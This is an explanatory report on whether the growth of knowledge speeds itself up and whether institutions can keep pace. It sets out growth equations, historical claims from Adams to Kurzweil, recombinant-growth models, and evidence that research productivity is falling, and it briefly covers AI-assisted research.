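# Does Knowledge Growth Accelerate Itself, and Can Institutions Keep Pace?

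## What it would mean for knowledge to speed up its own growth

The growth of knowledge is the increase in what people collectively know and can do. Economists treat it as the main source of long-run growth in living standards, and since the middle of the twentieth century historians and sociologists of science have tracked it by counting journals, papers, patents and scientists. Two claims about it recur. The first is that each finding helps produce the next, so discovery keeps getting faster. The second is that the people and institutions that must absorb the findings, from journal referees to parliaments, cannot speed up to match.

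Both worries are old. In 1613, half a century before the first scientific journal, the writer Barnaby Rich called the "multiplicity of books" one of the diseases of the age (quoted in Wang and Barabási, *The Science of Science*, 2021). The change is that artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work of research, including research on AI.

We can't say whether knowledge growth accelerates itself, or whether institutions can keep pace, without first defining the terms. "Knowledge" may mean the number of papers, the number of people writing them, or what those people have found out. "Accelerate" may mean that each decade adds more than the last, or that the percentage growth rate rises, which is a much stronger claim. Discovery can also speed up just because governments and firms pay for more of it, so "itself" matters too. "Keeping pace" covers tasks as different as checking a proof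 and passing a law.

### Output, effort and knowledge

Output is the easiest of these to count. Wang and Barabási estimate that the scientific literature doubled roughly every 12 years for over a century, interrupted only by the two world wars. But papers vary in how much knowledge they contain. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that knowledge separately in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. They took 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020, and treated each document as a belief and each citation as inheritance between beliefs. Their index measures how much the structure of this network reduces uncertainty, compared with the same documents without that structure. The number of publications grew exponentially, while the index grew almost linearly.

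The straight line may come partly from the choice of index. The index is a difference between two entropies, entropy is logarithmic, and the logarithm of anything that grows exponentially rises in a straight line. Kang and colleagues also concede that the measure is new, that few scientists have adopted it, and that it doesn't account for what the papers mean.

A cruder measure points the same way, though. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) compares the volume of papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine with the breadth of topics they cover. Volume grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while breadth grew only a few times over. During the Second World War physicists published a fifth as much as before, but the range of topics did not shrink. This measure misses what a field learns about topics it already covers. Still, the wartime episode is hard to reconcile with the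 idea that papers and knowledge rise and fall together.

Research effort, the labour and money that go into producing new ideas, can also grow without knowledge growing any faster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures American research effort as investment in research and other intellectual products, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra labour and capital do not explain, stayed flat or drifted down. Research productivity, which economists define as the growth rate of knowledge divided by research effort, therefore fell.

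Bloom and colleagues use productivity as a proxy for the knowledge stock, the accumulated ideas available to researchers, which economists write as A. A proxy is necessary because nobody knows of a unit for counting ideas. For a single technology, the proxy is usually its efficiency, such as the number of transistors on a chip. All of these proxies are incomplete. Productivity figures, for instance, leave out most of what astronomers have learned, because little of it changes what an economy can make.

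### The growth equation

Once someone has settled on a measure of A, the simplest description of growth that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = k·A^E

The amount of new knowledge arriving per year equals a constant, k, times the existing stock raised to the power E. The exponent E measures the strength of the feedback, as the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when the stock rises by 1 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes this exponent as r in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but this report uses E because economists use r for the returns to research effort.

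Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^(E−1). If E is above 1, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates. If E is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If E is below 1, the rate falls, although knowledge keeps growing. If E is 0, the existing stock of knowledge doesn't affect discovery, and knowledge grows by the same absolute amount every year.

E is the sum of the strengths of all the routes by which knowledge feeds back into its own growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate it for AI systems that help to improve AI. In one route, a better algorithm changes how hard the next one is to find. In another, it makes AI systems more capable, and those systems help with the search. The strength of each route is the product of the strengths of its steps. Suppose, for illustration,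 that the direct route has a strength of 0.4 and the indirect route has two steps of strength 0.5 and 0.8. Then E is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, and the growth rate falls even though both feedback loops work. Feedback is therefore a much weaker condition than acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have some feedback.

They reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for a growth rate that keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. This is the precise sense of "accelerates itself", and it explains why a smooth historical curve cannot settle the matter. A field can grow at a steady exponential rate with E well below 1, provided that someone keeps adding researchers. (The economist Charles Jones's version of the equation has researchers in it as a separate term for this reason.)

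Doubling times make the differences concrete. For any E other than 1, integrating the equation gives the time that knowledge takes to grow from A to 2A:

A^(1−E) · (2^(1−E) − 1) / (k·(1−E))

The next doubling starts from 2A, so the first factor becomes 2^(1−E) times as large and nothing else changes. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the rest follow:

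| E | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Years to reach 16 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14.1 | 20 | 28.3 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 18.8 |

With E = 1.5, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit within about 34 years. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord recounts an early example, with E = 2, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines taking over the research that makes machines faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the machines then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the whole series ends within four years.

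On the E = 1.5 path, the twentieth doubling would take about five days, and well before then some step that the equation leaves out, such as building a machine or waiting for an experiment, would limit the speed. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date at which the model reaches infinity as physicists treat a singularity, as a sign that the model must break down somewhere earlier. The model may still be useful up to that point, since a hyperbola could describe several orders of magnitude of progress before it failed, just as an exponential describes a bacterial colony well until the food runs short. Ord also shows that some growth outruns every exponential without ever reaching infinity, so a rising growth rate does not by itself imply a finite end date.

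The equation is hard to test, partly because small differences in E near the threshold have enormous long-run consequences but almost no visible effect early on. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years. With E = 1.05, the second takes 9.7 years and the curve reaches infinity after roughly 290 years. With E = 0.95, the second takes 10.4 years and the curve never reaches infinity. Data on discovery are far too noisy to distinguish the two cases.

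The other difficulty is the scale. Ord's example is chess, where researchers rate programs by Elo score and often report linear progress. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Taking the logarithm of A turns growth with E = 1 into growth with E = 0, even though the underlying progress is the same. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date still does so on the logarithmic scale, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite together. But growth that is exponential, or faster than exponential, on one scale is often not so on the other. A claim that knowledge is accelerating therefore means little without a stated measure. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this. They choose units in which a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth, and they suggest that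 a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### Why steady growth feels like acceleration

People inside an exponential process tend to report that it is speeding up, and in one sense they are right, because the absolute gains keep rising. A stock of 100 that doubles every ten years gains 100 in the first decade, then 200, 400 and 800, while its growth rate stays at about 7 per cent a year. Absolute gains rise whenever E is above zero, so growth can seem to accelerate even while its rate falls. With E = 0.5, the same stock gains 100, 134, 169 and 203 over the four decades, while annual growth falls from 8.3 per cent to 3.1.

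In *Doubling Time* (2000), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson describes looking along the shelves of the *Astrophysical Journal*, which began in 1895, in a library at Princeton. Tyson found that, adjusted for page size, half of the journal's whole run had appeared in the previous fifteen years. The same had been true fifteen years earlier, and fifteen years before that. Tyson also cites prefaces from 1852, 1860 and 1890 whose writers all marvelled at the unusual speed of discovery in their own day.

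The same arithmetic explains the famous remark by Derek de Solla Price, the historian who first charted the growth of science, that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. This is true in every generation if the number of scientists grows at a constant rate and their working lives do not change much. Wang and Barabási explain this clearly but still describe a literature with a constant 12-year doubling time as "accelerating", which shows how easily the two senses of the word are confused.

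Tyson did not think the large number of papers was just padding, and proposed testing this by how long a researcher can stop reading journals before falling behind. Over Tyson's career, that time had shrunk from years to months. The test is a good measure of the burden on readers, but it cannot distinguish faster growth of knowledge from faster growth of papers, since a reader falls behind in either case.

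### What keeping pace involves

The burden on readers is part of the question of whether institutions can keep pace, and "keeping pace" also covers three separate jobs. Someone has to check whether a result is right, understand it well enough to explain it, teach it and build on it, and, where a discovery changes what people can do, make rules for it before the consequences arrive. An institution can be quick at one of these jobs and slow at the others.

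One event in late 2026 displayed all of them. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step. The checking took a day. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs verified the reasoning.

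The certificate did not bring understanding with it. For most of the history of mathematics, a proof convinced people only if they could follow it. The Hindustan Times points out in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that software such as Lean lets a proof convince people even if they can't follow it. Alpöge admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, was blunter: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Another mathematician, William Thurston, argued in 1994 that proofs matter in so far as they help people think more clearly, and by that standard most of the work still lay ahead.

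The rules also lagged, though in a small way. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem, and its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The institute had not decided whether to pay, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A prize committee can deliberate slowly without harming anyone, but a regulator facing a new drug or weapon has less time.

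Speed matters differently in checking, explaining and regulating new findings, but the growth equation has implications for all three. Suppose that an institution always takes five years to absorb a finding in any of these ways. If knowledge doubles every ten years, the institution has always dealt with about 71 per cent of the stock. Its backlog grows, but only in proportion to the stock. If E = 0.5 and the first doubling again takes ten years, the share rises from 73 per cent after one doubling to 90 per cent after four, even though the institution never gets faster. If E = 1.5, the share falls from 69 per cent to 40 per cent over the same doublings and continues to fall, unless the institution keeps shortening its delay.

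These shares give every finding equal weight, which no real institution should do. Most findings need no rule and many need no careful check, so an institution can tolerate a large backlog if it chooses well which findings to handle. If it chooses badly, it can fall behind on the few that matter even while growth is slow.

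## The case that each discovery makes the next one easier

People make discoveries out of earlier discoveries, so a society that knows more should discover faster, and each new finding adds to what it knows. Some defenders of this view started from a curve that seemed to bend upwards, and others from an account of how inventors work.

### Henry Adams and the ten-year doubling

In his essay *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress because nineteenth-century society already measured itself by coal output. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

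Six doublings in sixty years make a 64-fold rise, but Adams was counting power, and over those years engines became three or four times better at getting power out of each ton of coal. The tonnage must therefore have grown between 16 and 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Efficiency, the part of the rise that most resembles knowledge, doubled only every 30 to 38 years. Adams also applied his rate to steamships. In 1905 passengers could cross the ocean on ships with engines of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought this accurate enough, but he named no ship of 1835 for comparison.

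A constant ten-year doubling means an E of only 1. To show acceleration, Adams needed doublings to have taken longer in earlier centuries, but he had no data for them. He proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and said the exact period mattered little. He also suggested a "formula of squares", in which the force of each century is the square of the force of the century before. Under that rule the doubling time halves every hundred years, so growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Adams chose the formula because it was simple, and said that any other would do as well.

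Adams then projected that if progress kept up its nineteenth-century pace, Americans alive in 2000 would have limitless power at their command, and the nineteenth century would seem as childlike to them as the fourth. Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal power about a thousandfold by 2000, but it grew far less than that. Adams had partly allowed for this, writing that if the human mind behaved like a plant, it must reach its limits of growth.

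In the same chapter, Adams recalled that the number of people pursuing new forces had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. He took this as a sign of how strongly the new forces attracted people. An economist would call it a rise in research effort, which could explain why knowledge kept doubling even if no discovery made the next one easier.

### Why a larger stock should yield more inventions

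Adams compared the mind to a comet falling towards the sun, but the comparison doesn't explain the acceleration. The sociologist William Ogburn proposed a cause in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, first published in 1922. (The same book introduced "cultural lag", his name for the delay before laws and customs adjust to a material invention.) Ogburn argued that an invention is mostly a new arrangement of existing things. The makers of the telegraph already had electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, and little beyond the sounder and the code was new. Need alone was not enough, since people had wanted faster transport and healthier babies for thousands of years before they had the earlier discoveries that made either possible.

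The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan wrote in *William Fielding Ogburn* (Society for the History of Technology, 1959) that Ogburn expected inventions to accumulate roughly exponentially, because the number of possible combinations grows with the number of things to combine. Ogburn compared the process to compound interest, with jumps whenever one invention opened the way to many others.

Ogburn also had to show that the stock of earlier inventions mattered more than the talent of inventors. Skeletons from before the last ice age differ little from modern ones, so he took human ability to be nearly constant and concluded that it could not explain the enormous changes in culture since then. He and his colleague Dorothy Thomas also collected 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, as the historian Benoît Godin (2010) recounts in *Innovation Without the Word*.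 These included the calculus, devised by both Newton and Leibniz; sunspots, reported by four observers in 1611; and the conservation of energy, which five people arrived at between 1842 and 1847. Ogburn concluded that if neither Newton nor Leibniz had lived, some other mathematician would have found the calculus.

In *Social Change* (1924), a review of the book, the psychologist Floyd Allport objected that Ogburn gave no list of inventions that only one person had made, so readers could not tell how common duplication was. Allport added that someone with enough ability still has to conceive the idea. Ogburn had already answered the complaint about the list by arguing that nobody has reason to reinvent something widely known, so having a single inventor does not show whether others could have made it. This is fair, but it also means nobody can work out what share of inventions was inevitable.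 Some entries on Ogburn's list are not simultaneous, such as Lobachevsky's work of 1840 on parallel lines, which is paired with Saccheri's of 1733.

Even a perfect list would support only part of the theory. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that discoveries can't happen until their ingredients exist, but not that a bigger stock of ingredients makes discovery faster. People would also duplicate one another's work if E were 0.5 and the growth rate were falling. Duplication even counts slightly against acceleration, since five people who find the same law have used five people's effort to make one discovery.

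### Weitzman's model and its limit

The economist Martin Weitzman turned the idea into a model of economic growth in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared developing new ideas to breeding plants at an agricultural station, where each successful cross of existing plants can become a parent of new ones.

A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the ideas more than quadruples the pairs. The economist Matt Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a case that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers try every pair once, 1 per cent of pairs succeed, and each success joins the stock. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, 6,076 of them untried. Clancy then assumes that each trial costs $1 million. The table continues the calculation, rounding the number of successes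 down each time.

| Period | Ideas | Untried pairs | Cost of trying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The stock of ideas grows by 40 or 50 per cent a period for several periods, then triples, then grows ninefold. Growth accelerates because each new idea can pair with every existing one. If 1 per cent of pairings succeed, a new idea produces one successor on average when the stock is 100, and ten when it is 1,000. Below 100, it produces fewer than one, so each round of inventions can be smaller than the last. A society that starts with 50 ideas and the same success rate stops at 74.

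This is the strongest form of the view, because one simple rule produces both a long period of slow growth and a sudden take-off. Clancy cites a 2019 paper by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman that extends the idea to a model in which nobody plans anything. People tinker with the objects around them and keep whatever works, and growth still goes from slow to very fast. Koppl and his colleagues infer that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere eventually, although their model does not explain why it happened in Britain in the eighteenth century. The economist Michael Kremer added a loop through population, in which better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas.

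Weitzman's own conclusion was more cautious than the table suggests, and the last row shows why. The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. Trying every pair would cost less than a tenth of that in period 5, but more than all of it in period 6. From then on, growth depends on how many combinations people can afford to develop, not on how many are possible. Weitzman held that this capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones sets the ultimate limit.

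The model then settles into exponential growth. Part of the income from each technology pays for research, which produces a roughly fixed number of further technologies, much as each animal in a well-fed population has a fixed number of young. In the growth equation, E falls to 1. This result depends on the share of combinations that work staying constant. In Weitzman's analysis, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine and matter enough to production, and it can become infinite if they become easier to combine. The model gives no way to determine which of these is true.

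### What happens when ideas differ in quality

Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found it disappointing that Weitzman's growth rate does not depend on the combinations. Weitzman counts useful ideas, as if the light bulb were valuable because it gave people a second source of light besides the candle. Jones instead counts only the best recipe for each purpose, so a new combination matters only if it beats the current best.

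Improvement then gets harder very quickly. If the quality of new recipes follows a normal distribution centred on zero, then by Clancy's figures a researcher must try two recipes on average to beat a technology of quality 0, about six to beat quality 1, and more than three million to beat quality 5. Jones proves more generally that after K independent trials, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. For a typical thin-tailed distribution, in which very good recipes are extremely rare, the quality of the best recipe rises only with the logarithm of K.

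The rapid growth in the number of possible combinations cancels this out. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. The quality of the best recipe therefore grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated. If that number grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity. But in Jones's model, the number of evaluated ingredients grows steadily only because population growth keeps adding researchers. The model therefore predicts steady exponential growth that depends on an outside input, not self-sustaining acceleration.

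Jones also collects evidence that invention works by combination. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that novel combinations of existing technologies accounted for half of American patents in the 1800s and more than three-quarters in recent decades. They also found that inventors still draw on more than 80 per cent of the technologies ever developed. These findings support Ogburn's mechanism much better than a list of coincidences does, though they don't show what growth rate results.

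Clancy points out that each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so if researchers had to pay to test every recipe, the cost would outgrow any economy and progress would slow. The researchers in Jones's model must therefore be able to discard almost all of the recipes for free. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that mathematicians do something like this, since useless combinations never come to mind. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), whose model Clancy also describes, assume that this skill weakens as the number of combinations grows, and in their model progress slows without stopping. They doubt that AI can remove the limit for good. Just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms. But they do expect AI to help at any scale by bringing researchers knowledge that they would not otherwise have found.

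### Recombination with the help of AI

If developing combinations is what limits growth, then a machine that can develop them should restart the acceleration. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model how firms would use such a machine. Each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Close pairs succeed more often, but distant pairs, such as the physics and finance that together make econophysics, add more knowledge when they succeed and open more paths for others. In the model, AI does a given share of the research tasks and helps most with distant pairs.

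At low levels of automation, firms do reach further. But a firm profits from an innovation only until a competitor replaces it, and AI makes competitors faster too. A distant success is especially risky because it opens new paths that rivals will use. Past a certain level of automation, firms therefore return to safer combinations that are closer together. In the main simulation, the distance peaks when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising because the smaller innovations arrive more often. In another simulation, where distant successes open up more opportunities and firms crowd each other less, the distance peaks at about 25 per cent automation. Growth peaks at about 70 per cent and then falls.

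The slowdown depends on several assumptions. The parameter values are illustrative, and Bazzichi and colleagues show that automation would never shorten the distance if distant successes opened no more paths than close ones. The mechanism also depends on the fear of losing a monopoly, which shouldn't affect a university mathematician in the same way. And they assume that the price of AI rises in step with the stock of knowledge, which keeps the growth rate constant along each growth path. We can therefore use the model to compare growth rates at different levels of automation, but not to determine whether AI would push E above 1.

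The economist Joshua Gans found a different pattern in two 2025 papers that Bazzichi and colleagues summarise. In his models, a modest AI encourages safe, incremental work, and only a very capable one sends researchers towards novel questions. Growth can slow in that case too, but because researchers spread out so widely that they fill in little of the space between known points. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite mixed evidence from real research. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. But Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

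Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, builds the feedback in more directly. Chemists call a reaction autocatalytic when its product speeds it up. Dolgonosov writes v for the knowledge produced per year and sets

dv/dt = a·v²·(1 − b·v) − c·v

The squared term is the feedback, and on its own it would make v infinite at a finite date. The factor in brackets slows growth to reflect shortages of energy, money and other resources. The last term accounts for obsolete knowledge and effort wasted on false information. If these two limits are strong enough relative to the feedback (when 4bc is greater than a), production falls to zero from any starting point. If they are weaker, production rises or falls to a plateau, unless it starts too low, in which case it falls to zero.

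Dolgonosov fitted the equation to international patent applications since 1998. The fitted curve levels off around 2020, at about 300,000 applications a year, and he expects AI to start a new climb towards a higher plateau. The fit is weak evidence for the feedback, since many processes produce an S-shaped curve and he assumes the squared term instead of testing it against alternatives. If applications stay at 300,000 a year, the stock of knowledge on this measure grows linearly, so its growth rate falls. The forecast is also hard to refute, because any rise in applications can be taken as the start of the new phase, and the lack of one as a longer plateau.

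### Kurzweil and the trouble with milestones

The best-known modern version of the view is the law of accelerating returns, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil put forward in 2001. Kurzweil held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of its first years. If the first decade brings 20 years' worth, the second 40, the third 80 and so on, the ten decades add up to 20,460. That figure alone requires only Adams's ten-year doubling, with E equal to 1.

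*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating—Because You've Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, disputes the forecast. It points out that American patents grew by 3.8 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015, doubling about every 19 years, and that productivity growth was very low. It also argues that change was faster in the early twentieth century than in the early twenty-first. American utilities generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926, doubling about every five years. New industries grow quickly from a small base, so this comparison weakens the forecast less than it seems to. ITIF's figures also stop in 2017, before AI systems did much research.

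Supporters of the law often turn to milestones instead. They list great events, from the origin of life through farming and printing to the computer, and the gaps between them shrink towards the present. But people remember recent events better, and that alone can produce the pattern. Suppose that important events happen at a steady rate, and that an event's chance of getting onto the list is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then hold as many events from between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago as from between 100 and 200 years ago, or between 10 and 20. The gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before the present, so they form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and events seem to become infinitely frequent at the moment the list was drawn up. Adams did something similar in 1904 when he counted four "impossibilities" that had come true before he was six: the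 ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype.

A defender can reply that different people independently draw up similar lists. That makes it less likely that one author picked events to suit the theory, but it doesn't remove the bias toward recent events, because all the authors look back from nearly the same date. Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. If memory causes the bunching, events on a list from 1900 should bunch up around 1900. A better reply is to measure something continuously instead of listing events, as engineers do with computer speed. ITIF answers that a computer that is twice as fast is not twice as valuable, so the conclusion still depends on what is measured.

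Many earlier generations also believed that their age was moving faster than any before it. ITIF quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 compared the changes then under way with the shift from barbarism to civilisation, alongside very similar claims from 2014. Adams wrote that people in every age had complained that nature hurried them, and he thought they were right. But these complaints are no evidence of acceleration, because steady exponential growth gives the same impression. Adams also recalled that for two generations in the nineteenth century, educated people, including John Stuart Mill, had instead expected the explosion of new power to give way to a stationary period.

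## The case that discoveries get harder and growth depends on rising effort

The number of people doing research has multiplied since Henry Adams wrote, and each of them has had a larger stock of knowledge to draw on. If knowledge makes discovery easier, both changes should have sped up economic growth, but growth did not speed up in the twentieth-century United States. Charles Jones argues that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, and that growth held steady only because firms and governments kept adding researchers.

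### Romer's model and the missing acceleration

For decades the standard theory of growth took technology as given. In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow attributed 87.5 per cent of the rise in American output per worker between 1909 and 1949 to technical factors and the rest to extra capital. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for the Roots of Progress website, recounts that Solow's model did not explain where technical progress came from.

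Paul Romer supplied an explanation in 1990, in a paper that later won a Nobel prize. Ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time without using it up. A patent lets an inventor charge for making the product, which gives firms a reason to pay for research. It does not stop other inventors from studying the design and learning from it. Each new design therefore makes every researcher more productive, and Romer assumed that it does so in direct proportion:

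dA/dt = δ·L·A

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The growth rate is δ·L, so a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing exponentially forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer recognized how much depended on the last term, writing that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model" and that only evidence could show whether research opportunities were running out.

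Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by 1987. On Romer's equation, growth should have risen from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent, but growth in income per person hardly changed. The blogger Scott Alexander calculated that, on the same equation, a 25-fold rise in researchers since 1930 would have raised growth to 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million by 2018.

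Romer came to accept Jones's view. In a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that some kind of diminishing returns were needed to fit both long-run growth and the large increase in the number of researchers.

### Adding difficulty to the equation

Jones kept Romer's structure but let the data decide the exponents:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

L is now research effort, and λ, the duplication exponent, measures how much discovery rises when more people work at once. Doubling effort doubles discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68 per cent if λ is 0.75, because some researchers work towards the same result, as the five discoverers of the conservation of energy did.

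The spillover exponent, φ, measures how strongly existing knowledge changes the rate of discovery when effort stays the same. It is positive if earlier findings mainly supply ingredients and tools, as Ogburn and Weitzman supposed, and negative if researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. φ could also be negative if discovery depends on chance and each invention has to beat the best existing one, as in a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum and in Jones's later model of recipes. Jack Scannell named the pharmaceutical version the "better than the Beatles" problem. The growing amount newcomers must learn before contributing also lowers φ. Romer's model is the special case in which λ and φ are both 1.

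Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ·L^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

The difficulty parameter, β, shows how quickly growth becomes harder to sustain. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If effort grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If knowledge grows at g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

As long as β is positive, the growth rate of knowledge moves towards λn/β. When knowledge grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows down. The reverse happens when it grows more slowly. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which economists have also begun to estimate for AI research.

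If λ = 1, β = 3 and effort grows at 3 per cent a year, knowledge grows at 1 per cent a year. With β = 3, φ is −2, so when the stock of knowledge doubles, the same researchers add a quarter as much new knowledge each year as before. Because the stock is also twice as large, its growth rate falls to an eighth of what it was.

If effort stops growing, knowledge still increases because the same researchers are still at work, but its growth rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent after 33 years and to 0.25 per cent after 100. The stock of knowledge takes 233 years to double, compared with about 70 if effort had kept growing, and nearly 1,900 more to double again.

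A one-time increase in research effort permanently raises the level of knowledge but not its growth rate. If a country triples its researchers and then lets their number grow at 3 per cent a year as before, knowledge grows faster for a time and ends up 44 per cent higher than it would have been. Its growth rate then returns to 1 per cent. In Romer's model, the same tripling would triple the growth rate permanently. In *Growth*, a review of such models, Jones (1998) describes the main difference between them as whether a larger population raises the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. This matters to governments because a permanent research subsidy would raise growth permanently in the first case but only temporarily in the second.

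### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1995) offered a possible way to defend Romer's side. Young accepted that more research had not brought faster growth, but suggested that a larger economy might develop more kinds of product, each of which needs its own researchers. In Young's example, if the number of types of contraceptive and the number of researchers both double, each type improves at the same speed as before. Research productivity could then be constant for every product even as it falls for the economy as a whole.

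Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity for single products as well as for the economy. They calculated effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives an "effective" number of researchers. This is meant to adjust for talent, assuming that less able researchers earn less. For the United States as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Most of the fall comes from a 23-fold rise in effort, and the rest from a slowdown in the economy's productivity growth from 1.82 to 1.01 per cent a year. With research productivity falling at that pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

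Computer chips are a well-known case of discoveries getting harder. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35 per cent a year, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold.

For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on agricultural research, using two measures of effort for each crop. For medicine, they compared the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease with the number of publications and clinical trials on it. In 1985 each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so discoveries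 in a field can get easier for a time.

Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on American stock markets that reported research spending, measuring research output as growth in sales, market value, staff numbers or sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of them, by 9 or 10 per cent a year on average. This is the weakest part of the evidence. The main sample leaves out decades in which a company shrank, and listed companies often grow fastest when they are young, so part of the decline may come from ageing. Bloom and colleagues checked the first problem by including the shrinking companies and counting their growth as 1 per cent, and the decline hardly changed. They offer the company figures only as a supplement to the case studies.

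The table gives the figures from the 2017 version of the paper. Where there are two, they come from different measures of effort.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
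| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | – |
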